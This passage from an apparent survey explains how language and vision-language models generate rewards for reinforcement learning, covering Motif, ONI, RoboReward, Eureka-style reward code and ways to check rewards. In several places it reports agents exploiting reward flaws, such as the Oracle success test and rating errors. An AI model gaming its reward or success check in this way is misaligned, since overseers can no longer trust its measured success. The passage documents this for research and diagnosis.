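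Motif still used the score, since the prompt told Llama 2 to favour a high score and the messages came from agents trained on it. However, the reward did not depend on skilled play in the collection. When Klissarov and colleagues discarded every pair that included an episode with a score above 700, performance fell only slightly. It broke down completely only when they cut the collection to a few tens of thousands of pairs. A prompt with no advice about what to prefer also worked, though less well.

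Other tasks gave a reward only for reaching a certain depth. For the second dungeon level, Motif learned faster than an agent given a novelty bonus called RND, but reached a lower final success rate. For the third and fourth levels, agents trained on the task reward alone or with RND never succeeded. Motif made significant progress with its own reward and did better with the task reward added. On a harder task, finding a character called the Oracle, Motif reached a success rate of about 30%, mostly by exploiting a flaw in the success test.

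Larger versions of Llama 2 gave better rewards, and success on the third-level task rose with each increase in model size, from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They saw no significant difference between the two sizes on the score and Oracle tasks. By then, a small model had probably learned enough about the early game to label its messages.

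Klissarov and colleagues also tested whether changing the specification changed the agent's behaviour. They compared each new agent with one whose prompt contained no advice, over five runs.

| Added instruction | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold, but avoid fighting and descending | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon, but avoid fighting and gold | Descents | +17% | 9% to 26% |
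| Fight, but avoid gold and descending | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

The gain in descents may be small because none of the ten messages that rose most in the ranking under the second instruction mentions stairs, perhaps because "You descend the stairs." already ranked near the top. The language model followed the third instruction almost too literally, also ranking messages about attacking the player's dog higher.

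### Why a door can be worth a reward

"The door opens." was among the highest-scoring messages. Opening a door earns no points in NetHack, but Llama 2 preferred this message because doors lead to new rooms, which may hold gold or stairs. Rewarding the agent for opening doors makes credit assignment easier. Suppose the agent finds gold fifty steps after it opens a door. If it is rewarded only for the gold, the algorithm has to learn that opening the door mattered and most of the moves in between did not. A reward for opening the door reinforces that action immediately.

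A judge that favours promising situations is estimating how well things are likely to go from there. This estimate is called a *value function* in reinforcement learning, and the best possible one is also the ideal potential for shaping. In their October 2024 comparison of the four routes from text to reward, Klissarov and colleagues tested how closely the learned reward resembles a value function. In a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the learned reward marked fetching the key and unlocking the door as important. With this reward, the agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps it needed when rewarded only for reaching the goal.

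They also compared the learned rewards with the value functions of agents at different stages of training, and the match grew closer as the agents improved. In Wordle, a word-guessing game in which colours show which letters are right, the rewards correlated almost perfectly with the values of a near-optimal player. The correlation became very poor when they altered the game's colour code, because the model's ability to look ahead depends on its familiarity with the rules.

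Motif rewards promising events directly, rather than changes in a potential, so it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. An agent can earn the reward for a door whether or not anything useful lies behind it. Even "The door resists!", which NetHack prints when an attempt to open a door fails, rose in the ranking under the instructions to collect gold or to descend.

### Labelling messages during training

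Motif needs its messages collected before training starts. Zheng and colleagues point out that this can defeat the purpose, because gathering varied messages usually requires an agent that already plays reasonably well. For Motif, that agent needed the game score as a dense reward and a billion extra steps, even when the final task was to find a staircase. Labelling also takes several days of GPU time.

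Their system, ONI, labels messages while the agent trains. A separate server runs the language model, and the agent continues to play without waiting for it. The server takes the newest unlabelled messages first. With Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, it labelled about 810,000 captions during a run of two billion steps, roughly one for every 2,500 steps. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to turn the answers into a reward:

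- *Retrieval*: the model marks each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the program stores the answer in a table. A helpful message earns 1, and an unhelpful or unlabelled one earns 0.
- *Classification*: the model gives the same yes-or-no labels, but a network learns to predict them, so it can also judge messages that the language model has never seen.
- *Ranking*: the model chooses between pairs, and a preference model learns scores with the Bradley–Terry loss, as in Motif.

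Over five runs per task, classification matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. Retrieval did slightly worse than classification. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse while classification held up, which shows the benefit of a network that can generalise.

Ranking did not perform significantly better than classification, even though only ranking can give a large find a higher reward than a small one. Zheng and colleagues suspect that their tasks were too easy to show the difference, since they all take place early in the game, where the same few messages recur.

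A simpler method replaced the language model with an embedding that averages over the words in a message. It compared this with an embedding of the goal and added a term to account for repeats within an episode. On the standard tasks it came surprisingly close to Motif and ONI, but without the term for repeats it failed completely. Much of the success on these tasks may therefore come from rewarding new messages that sound roughly relevant.

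With the rival method, agents behaved practically the same whether the goal was "collect gold but do not kill monsters" or "kill monsters but do not collect gold", because the two sentences contain the same words and their embeddings are practically the same. With ONI, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

In some settings, labelling during training is necessary. In their 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues tried to replace Motif's count with an instruction. They showed the language model two sequences of messages instead of two single messages, and asked it to avoid repetitive sequences. This worked about as well as the count when the model kept labelling new experience and the reward could take earlier messages into account. If either condition was missing, performance collapsed. A fixed set of labels covers the behaviour of earlier agents, but the new agent may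 soon do things that haven't been labelled.

### Comparing images

Few environments provide text descriptions of what happens in them. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to images. The system samples two images from the agent's recent experience and asks a VLM to describe both and compare how well they meet the goal. A second prompt turns that answer into a label. The system discards ties, fits a preference model to the remaining labels, and updates the model as the agent trains. For a new task, the designer writes only a goal such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole".

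Wang and colleagues tested agents trained on rewards learned from a VLM's preferences on seven tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling. On all seven, these agents outperformed those trained on CLIP scores or on direct ratings from the same VLM. On six, they did at least as well as agents whose labels came from the benchmark's own reward. They did better on one of the six, sweeping a cube into a hole, probably because the hand-written reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

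To help the VLM focus on the object in the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the arm invisible in the images. For cloth folding, they used GPT-4V, a stronger VLM, because Gemini Pro did badly on that task. The method also assumes that an image shows how well the agent is doing.

The VLM was right more often than wrong on every task. It was more accurate when the two images differed more in progress, and it declared more ties when they were nearly identical. The resulting reward had many small dips along a successful run, but it was good enough to train on.

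### Choices versus scores

The experiments with direct ratings show one reason to ask for preferences instead. Wang and colleagues asked the VLM to rate each image from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that the robot had achieved the goal, and trained a network to predict the ratings. For opening a drawer, the network learned to return zero at every step. Most of the ratings were probably 0, because nearly every image early in training shows a closed or barely open drawer. But when the VLM compares two images, it can still prefer a drawer that is open by two centimetres to a closed one.

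Choices also tolerate random mistakes. Suppose a judge picks a over b in a fraction q of comparisons. Taken alone, those comparisons give the lowest loss when

r(a) − r(b) = log(q / (1 − q))

If the judge is right 90% of the time, the gap is 2.2. At 60%, the gap shrinks to 0.4 but still has the right sign. Only a judge that is wrong more than half the time reverses the order. However, the size of the gap reflects how consistently the judge chooses a, not how much better a is. A slight but obvious improvement can produce a larger gap than an important one that is hard to see.

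In the October 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World without any reward from the environment. Only rewards learned from preferences worked in all four domains. Direct ratings did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse on NetHack, and embeddings did worst. The comparison is somewhat unfair to embeddings because the text encoder was small, while the preferences came from Llama 3.

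ONI's results are evidence against a general rule that comparisons work better than direct ratings. Its yes-or-no labels, which are direct ratings with two levels, did as well as ranking. The problem with direct ratings may therefore be that a model cannot apply fine scales consistently, rather than that it judges one event at a time.

Neither format helps if the model misinterprets the scene. When PaliGemma, a small open VLM, supplied the preferences for a task of sweeping a cube into a hole, the success rate was only 15%. Klissarov and colleagues then trained PaliGemma to caption images of the task, using about 100 examples written by GPT-4o, and the success rate rose substantially.

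### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Averaging over many labels removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. For example, Llama 2 tended to favour longer messages, and more of its labels would teach the preference model that bias more precisely. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied errors that depend on what the judge sees, such as more frequent mistakes when two clips look alike. They flipped between 10% and 40% of otherwise correct labels in tasks with simulated robots. A leading method for filtering out bad labels, which relies on errors being spread evenly, performed poorly on some of these patterns, and methods without a filter did better in most settings. They also found that language models' errors resemble these patterned errors.

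One response is to check the doubtful labels. *ROVED*, the system in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), generates labels from embeddings and compares each one with the preference model's prediction. Networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so a strong disagreement suggests that the label is wrong. The system sends uncertain pairs to a more reliable judge. It performed at least as well as PEBBLE, an established method that gets all its labels from that judge, while using 50–80% fewer of the judge's labels.

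Another response is to limit the damage that a wrong label can do. In the shaping method of Müller and Kudenko, the preference model supplies only a potential, which they define as

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^−r(s))

for every state that does not end the episode. The potential always stays below 0.9, so the last move into the goal, which pays 1, still earns at least 0.1 after shaping, however badly the VLM has misjudged the state before it. This allowed them to use small VLMs and a single query per label.

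*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies RL-VLM-F's labelling method to a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the robot does not have to explore while it learns. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) shows the VLM the first, middle and last frame of each clip, which can show movement that a single image cannot. It then trains the policy directly on the VLM's choices, without a preference model.

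### Feedback in sentences

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, much less than a comment such as "The first half is good, but go above the clock." In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) used a language model only to translate people's comments into rewards, not to make the judgments itself.

In their main experiment, 26 participants watched an agent move through a grid with landmarks such as a clock and a couch. They could see a target path that the agent could not, and they wrote a comment after each attempt. GPT-4o received the comment, the agent's route and the positions of the landmarks, and returned a list of squares, each labeled 1 for good or 0 for bad. The program updated its reward estimate for each square, and the agent then took the route with the highest estimated reward.

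After four comments, 25.5% of the agents followed the target path exactly, compared with 25.0% when the true label was given for every square visited and 0% when participants chose between two routes. The 0% is weak evidence on its own, because four choices can distinguish at most 16 possibilities, far fewer than the number of routes. The comparison with the true labels is more informative. Comments did better after the first round, and they can point to squares the agent has not visited, while the true labels cover only the squares on its route.

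The result depended on how people wrote. Without instructions, no agent followed the path exactly, because participants referred to things the model had no information about, such as "the gray path". A short list of advice raised label accuracy by 19.1%, to 70.6%.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tried to make a Rubik's cube show an orange X on its front face. The agent succeeded after ten comments. With a hand-written reward for each correct square, it got stuck with three of the five squares orange. A person watching, by contrast, could tell it which corner was still wrong. The designers had to write a new prompt for each environment to explain what its states meant.

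The case for comments is strongest when feedback is scarce. Motif could use half a million choices because a program made them, so it mattered less that each one carried little information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for training language models, where the usual signal is a single bit for each attempt, however long the attempt.

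## Progress ratings from vision-language models and reward code from language models

Direct ratings did badly in the 2024 drawer experiment, but developers have since trained VLMs specifically to rate robot videos. Other developers use a language model to write the reward as a program. The choice between these methods depends mostly on whether a program can read the state of the environment.

### From a video to a rating

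A rating model receives the text specification and frames from a video, and returns a number whose meaning depends on the model. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and sorts them by what they estimate. Some estimate whether the task is done, and others estimate how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much time or future reward remains. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean a 60% chance of success or a task that is 60% complete.

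*RoboReward* uses a VLM that watches a whole episode and grades the final state from 1 to 5:

1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
4. Only one minor requirement is unmet.
5. Every requirement is met.

Its developers chose this scale after an experiment with a simulated robot arm. They trained VLMs to predict a success-or-failure label, a five-level progress grade, or a continuous progress value, and used each type of prediction as the reward. The arm learned nearly as well from the two progress rewards as from the simulator's true success signal, but much worse from the predicted success label. Five levels worked as well as a continuous scale, and people can apply them more consistently.

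Some methods use a VLM without this extra training. In TOPReward, for example, the score is the probability that the VLM answers "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task.

### Teaching a model what failure looks like

Most recorded robot episodes are successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on these could learn to answer 5 every time. RoboReward created failures from the successes by either pairing a video with a different instruction or keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it is changed to cleaning the pot. GPT-5 mini planned the altered instructions and rejected examples whose grade did not fit. About 7,000 of the roughly 45,000 training examples came from RoboArena, where people had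 scored real attempts, many of them failures.

Training the smaller RoboReward model without the synthetic failures raised its average error on the full test set from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. On the RoboArena part, the error hardly changed (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). The synthetic failures therefore helped with robots and scenes that had no real failures to learn from, but did not improve the model's grading of real failures.

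Robometer, another 2026 model, also learns from comparisons. It predicts progress at each frame, success, and which of two trajectories is better. The comparisons let it learn from a failed episode even if nobody has labelled the robot's progress at each frame. Its training data contain more than a million trajectories, including failed and clumsy ones. It also trains on rewound videos, in which progress should fall. However, Liang and colleagues point out that a real setback, such as a dropped cup, does not look like a video played backwards.

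### From a rating to a reward

The simplest approach, used by RoboReward, is to give the agent the rating as a single reward at the end of the episode. This requires only one query per episode, but the agent must then work out which of its actions led to the rating, a problem known as credit assignment.

For a dense reward, the model estimates progress p after every step, and the agent receives the change:

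r_t = γp_t − p_{t−1}

This is potential-based shaping with p as the potential. With γ = 1, it is also the DELTA rule from MineCLIP. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and its progress goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1. With γ = 1, the rewards are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the robot then knocks the cup off and progress falls to 0.2, the next reward should be −0.8. But if the model doesn't detect the fall, the robot keeps full credit even though the cup is on the floor.

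Robo-Dopamine estimates the change directly. It compares the situation before and after, and returns a number H between −1 and 1. A positive H is a fraction of the remaining distance, and a negative H is a fraction of the progress so far:

p_new = p + H(1 − p) if H ≥ 0, and p + Hp if H < 0

If p is 0.4, an H of 0.5 raises progress to 0.7, and an H of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.35. Progress always stays between 0 and 1. However, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that errors can build up along a chain of such comparisons.

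RynnValue predicts how many seconds are left until the task is complete, so a slow but careful robot can get a worse value than a fast one in the same situation. Stage-aware models first identify the current stage of the task and then measure progress within it. Designers can turn a rating into a success label by setting a threshold, and a strict threshold gives some protection against over-optimistic ratings.

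### RoboRewardBench

RoboReward tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 robot videos whose grades a person had checked. The table shows some of the results as mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's grade and the correct one. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | All videos | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
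| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If all five grades were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2, and four of the 22 models had larger errors.

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with further training, which cut the error by 0.227 over all videos but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Part of the overall gain may come from test examples made the same way as the training examples. GPT-5 mini's second place also deserves some caution, because the model helped create and filter the synthetic examples.

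Accuracy varied a lot between collections of videos. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another, so an overall ranking does little to predict which model will work best on a particular robot.

The developers then used the ratings to train a real robot arm on two tasks it had not seen before. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
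|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, differences of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance, but the gap between the two models on the monkey task is too large to be explained that way. More accurate rating models also produced better policies in the simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

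Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made some errors that a person would easily avoid. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the developers asked it to describe the video of the drawer that stayed closed, it correctly listed the objects on the table. But it also described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, although the video showed no clear grasp or movement of the drawer. The model seems to have described what usually happens in such a scene.

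### Where rating models stand in late 2026

Newer benchmarks test how ratings change during an episode as well as the final grade. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 2,792 recordings of 35 tasks for two-armed robots. The table shows results for six models that saw no example of the task, all on a scale where 100 is best.

| Model | Success above failure | Exact instruction | Forward order | Reversal | Repeated scenes | Overall |
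|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90 | 70 | 94 | 83 | 91 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | 47 | 99 | 96 | 90 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89 | 50 | 93 | 89 | 52 | 42 |
| Robometer 4B | 81 | 29 | 86 | 89 | 2 | 33 |
| TOPReward 32B | 60 | 26 | 94 | 25 | 91 | 20 |
| RoboReward 8B | 31 | 13 | 83 | 43 | 82 | 2 |

The first column shows how often a successful episode got a higher final score than a failed one. For the second column, Liu and colleagues kept a successful video and changed the object, action, placement or a constraint in the instruction. A model passed only if it scored the video higher with the true instruction than with any of the four altered ones. The third column measures whether scores rise as the task advances, and the fourth measures whether they also fall when the video runs backwards. "Repeated scenes" tests the order of scores in long tasks where the robot returns to similar-looking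 situations. The overall score also includes tests that the table leaves out.

TOPReward scores 94 for forward order but only 25 for reversal. Its progress ratings tend to rise as the video goes on, whatever happens in it. This makes both the 94 and its 91 for repeated scenes hard to interpret, since ratings that simply rise with time would do well on both tests.

RoboReward ranks last partly because of how the models were scored. Liu and colleagues counted two of its consistency measures as zero because its grades are whole numbers. The first column also counts ties as errors, and ties are common with only five grades. But the training objective clearly matters too. Robometer 4B and RoboReward 4B start from the same VLM, but Robometer 4B scored 89 on reversal and RoboReward 4B scored 44.

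Every model had trouble scoring mistakes and recoveries. Scores should fall when the robot makes an error, rise while it corrects the error, and fall again if the correction fails. Liu and colleagues checked the scores against this pattern for failed recoveries, successful recoveries, and errors the robot did not try to correct. Even the best model, which was given a demonstration of each task, matched the full pattern in only 39% of cases.

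Liang and colleagues found a similar weakness in 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, where the failures arose naturally. They compared 27 methods of rating the videos, including different ways of querying the same model. The best methods were good at ranking whole attempts. Among attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora each gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three-quarters of the time, while a random choice would pick it less than half the time.

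None of the models reliably detected lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 24% of the falls in progress when it received a video's frames in order. It caught 36% when it compared two frames at a time, but two-thirds of the falls it reported that way were false. RoboReward 4B caught 4%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Large Reward Models, which has separate queries for progress, completion and comparisons over time, caught 75% with its comparison query, but 93% of the falls it reported were false and it recognised only 17% of the rises.

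Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. General-purpose VLMs detected dropped objects fairly often but hardly responded when a robot neatly put an object in the wrong place. None of the models could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Extra cameras helped only models with separate inputs for them.

Liang and colleagues also show why a popular test can hide these problems. The test measures whether scores rise over time in successful videos. Scores based only on elapsed time get a perfect result, better than all of the models.

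These ratings are therefore good enough to pick the best of several attempts or to filter training data, and RoboReward's robot experiment shows that an end-of-episode grade can also train a policy on short tasks. Using the ratings as a reward at every step is riskier, because the agent can learn to exploit any error in them. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed visual reward raised the success rate but made the robot handle the wrong object more often.

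### Reward code

A language model can instead write the reward as a program. Two systems from 2023, Text2Reward and Eureka, established the approach. Text2Reward gives the language model the task description and a summary of the environment's objects and variables. The model returns a dense reward function in Python. People can then watch the trained agent and suggest changes.

Eureka automates the revision:

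1. A language model receives the task description and the environment's source code, and writes several reward programs.
2. Eureka discards programs that do not run, and trains a policy with each of the others in a fast simulator.
3. It measures how well each policy performs the task and keeps the best program.
4. The language model receives that program with its training statistics, including how each term of the reward changed during training, and writes improved versions.

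The statistics help the model decide what to change. For instance, a term that stays constant throughout training gives the agent no guidance, so the model can rescale or replace it.

The following invented program is for a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal:

```python
def reward_fn(info, success, memory):
    r = 1.0 if success else 0.0      # A: reached the goal
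    if info["carrying"] == "key" and not memory["key"]:
        r += 0.2                     # B: first time holding the key
        memory["key"] = True
    if info["door_open"] and not memory["door"]:
        r += 0.3                     # C: first time the door is open
        memory["door"] = True
    r -= 0.001                       # D: small cost for every step
    return r, memory
```

An agent that reaches the goal in 40 steps earns 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.04 = 1.46. One that opens the door and then wanders until step 300 earns 0.2. The entries in `memory` prevent the agent from collecting a bonus twice by dropping the key and picking it up again.

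### How reward code fails

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid worlds and simulated robots. It found two main kinds of mistake in the 49 revised programs it examined.

The first, in 23 programs, was *reward flooding*, where small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward. If reaching the goal gives 1, as in the example above, fifty steps forward give the same total. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

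The second, in 17 programs, was a misread interface. The language model confused the numbers that stand for actions, or used variables that did not exist. Such a program may run without an error message. In the example above, if the environment stored the key as "yellow key", the comparison with "key" would always be false and the agent would never receive bonus B.

To repair the programs, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes and checked its results. A high average reward with a success rate below 20% suggested reward hacking. If both reward and success were very low, the bonuses were probably too small. The language model then received its program, the results and the diagnosis, and wrote a new version, up to three times. The table shows the percentage success rates after full training, averaged over ten runs.

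| Task | Success reward only | First program | After revision | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 64.3 | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| MultiRoom (6 rooms) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

DoorKey is the key, door and goal task from the example. Its first programs averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. When Wang and colleagues trained repeatedly with the same program, the results barely varied, so most of the spread came from differences between programs.

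Revision helped most where the task had clear steps that the program could reward. In FourRooms, where the agent only has to find its way to a goal, every added reward made the results worse. In MultiRoom, where the agent has to cross six rooms, no reward made much difference. Revision also did not robustly improve results on simulated running and hopping, whose standard rewards are already dense.

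It is less clear how much the diagnosis itself contributed. When the language model received only the numbers and a request to improve the program, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also received a fixed list of common mistakes, but still no diagnosis, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap between this version and the full method could be chance. Much of the benefit may come from warning the model about typical mistakes, which takes almost no extra effort.

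The diagnosis could also be wrong. In a smaller test with three runs, switching off the check for reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, probably because the check had triggered revisions of working programs.

### Choosing between ratings and code

| | Ratings from a VLM | Reward code |
|---|---|---|
| Access to state | Camera images are enough | Needs named variables, such as positions and contacts |
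| Cost | A model query for every episode or step | Model queries and trial training runs at the start, then very little |
| Readability | A number, sometimes with an explanation that may be wrong | A program that people can read and edit |
| Typical errors | Imagined successes, missed setbacks, wrong object or place | Payments that drown out the goal, misread variables, missing requirements |

Reward code is usually the better first choice in a simulator, where exact positions and forces are available. The computation needed up front varies widely. Wang and colleagues needed one to four model queries for each reward, while Eureka trains policies for hundreds of candidate programs.

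On a real robot, the variables that reward code needs are often noisy or missing, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so ratings may be the only practical option. Rating each episode once, at its end, keeps the number of queries low. In RoboReward's experiment, 6,000 training steps with episodes of at most 70 steps required as few as 86 ratings.

Readable code makes errors easier to find, but it can still leave out part of the task. For example, a reward for moving a cup to a shelf may check the cup's position but not whether the robot has let go of it. A rating model might detect from an image that the gripper is still holding the cup, so some systems combine code with a rating model. CoRe, one of the methods in Liang and colleagues' survey, starts with a reward in code and adds a correction learned from a VLM's preferences.

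Eureka and the repair method of Wang and colleagues also need a separate measure of success to tell good programs from bad ones. A simulator can often provide this measure. When it cannot, a VLM could label success instead, but the revision would then favour programs that exploit the VLM's mistakes.

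## Checking a generated reward before and during training

A generated reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour even if it looks sensible on a few examples. Several checks need only recorded episodes, so a designer can run them before training. Other problems appear only during training, when the agent reaches states that the recorded episodes don't cover.

### Comparing the score with human labels

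The first check is to have people label a set of episodes as successes or failures and see how often the reward agrees. It can disagree in two ways. A *false positive reward* goes to behaviour that does not fulfil the specification, and a *false negative* withholds reward from behaviour that does. *Precision* is the share of rewarded episodes that really are successes, and *recall* is the share of successes that earn the reward. The F1 score combines them, and is low if either is low:

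F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MineCLIP's developers ran this check on the four creative tasks they used for training. For each task, people labelled 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. A program averaged the MineCLIP reward over each episode, sorted the averages into a high and a low cluster, and counted an episode as a success if its average was above the midpoint between the clusters. For five more complex tasks, the developers labelled 50 YouTube clips each and compared them with a set of negative clips. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

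| Task | MineCLIP | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Find Ocean | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig Hole | 99.4 | 80.6 |
| Find Nether Portal | 98.7 | 48.7 |
| Lay Carpet | 97.4 | 54.1 |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 24.5 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 71.7 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 62.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 52.9 |

The F1 of 63.7 for building a house is lower than the 66.7 a program would get by calling everything a success on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. Such a program would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

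A high F1 doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the task either. The original CLIP scored 98.4 on Find Ocean and 80.6 on Dig Hole, but agents trained on its reward rarely found the ocean and never dug a hole. The check averages the reward over a whole episode, so it doesn't test whether the reward guides the agent from one step to the next.

A test set of short episodes would also not reveal that a judge is less accurate on long ones. *OSReward* (2026) examined eight AI judges of agents that carry out tasks on a desktop computer, and 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. On episodes longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37, because the last five screenshots are not enough to confirm that the agent completed a long task.

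### When successes are rare

MineCLIP's test set had as many successes as failures, but an untrained agent hardly ever succeeds. Suppose that 1% of the states it visits are goal states, and that a detector recognises 90% of these but also fires on 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 states, the detector correctly rewards 90 of the 100 goal states and wrongly rewards 495 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of its 585 rewards, about 15%, are correct. On an evenly split test set, the same detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 92.

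If the detector recognised every goal state, the share of correct rewards would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share to 65%, or to 55% if the stricter setting caught only 60% of goal states. If the agent improves until 20% of the states it visits are goal states, 82% of the original detector's rewards will be correct. But an agent that learns to seek out false alarms may never reach that 20%.

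The test episodes should therefore come from agents like the one in training, in realistic proportions. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes a system that uses a VLM's score to decide which past experience an agent should learn from again. Its developers tested cut-offs for the score on 2,000 short clips from policies at six stages of training, from random to fully trained, and compared them by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how rare successes are, so the detector in the example scores 92.5% whether goal states make up 1% or 50% of the total. This limitation matters less for choosing what to replay than for a reward, where precision at a realistic success rate is a better guide.

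*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) used a larger test, with about 10,000 robot-arm episodes with known outcomes for each of four task groups. It requires high precision and enough recall to give the agent something to learn from.

### EPIC distance

Precision and recall need a cut-off between success and failure. *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares the raw scores with a reference reward, and needs no training run. It first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as potential-based shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

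D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Rocamonde and colleagues used EPIC to compare CLIP scores with a reference reward of 1 for goal states and 0 for all others. In this case the correlation has a simple form:

ρ = (σ_ref / σ_CLIP) × (mean score of goal states − mean score of other states)

Here σ_ref and σ_CLIP are the standard deviations of the reference reward and the CLIP score, and ρ measures how well the CLIP score separates goal states from other states, relative to its overall spread.

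Suppose half the states are goal states, so σ_ref is 0.5. If goal states score 0.30 on average, the others score 0.26 on average and σ_CLIP is 0.04, then ρ = (0.5/0.04) × 0.04 = 0.5, and the distance is 0.5. If only 1% are goal states, with the same means and the same spread within each group, the correlation falls to 0.11 and the distance rises to 0.67, close to that of an unrelated reward, even though the scoring rule is the same. Distances are therefore comparable only when they are computed on the same set of states.

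For the humanoid robot, Rocamonde and colleagues took images from every saved version of their best agent, which had trained with the largest CLIP model, and one of them labelled each image. An agent trained with a smaller model might find other poses that the model overrates and that are missing from this set. The EPIC distance shrank steadily as the CLIP models grew, but the robot learned to kneel only with the largest. The distance could therefore be used to rank the models, but not to predict which one would be good enough to train on.

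### Plotting the score along known episodes

A single number also doesn't show where the reward goes wrong. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP score against the angle of the pole in CartPole and the position of the car in MountainCar. With MountainCar's standard line drawing of the hill, the score peaked at roughly the right place, but the curve leading there was a poor guide for learning.

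For tasks with several steps, a designer can plot the score over a successful episode and compare it with the scores of deliberately spoiled copies. Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) did this in *FoMo rewards*, using a language model that receives a series of images from an episode. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the instruction, so values closer to zero are better. The researchers tested seven tabletop robot-arm tasks, with about 4,300 episodes each. The table shows average scores on three of the tasks.

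| Task | Correct | Played backwards | One frame repeated | Different episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object into a container | −6.55 | −32.30 | −19.33 | −34.81 |
| Move an object to two containers in order, then back | −9.71 | −9.83 | −10.08 | −94.69 |
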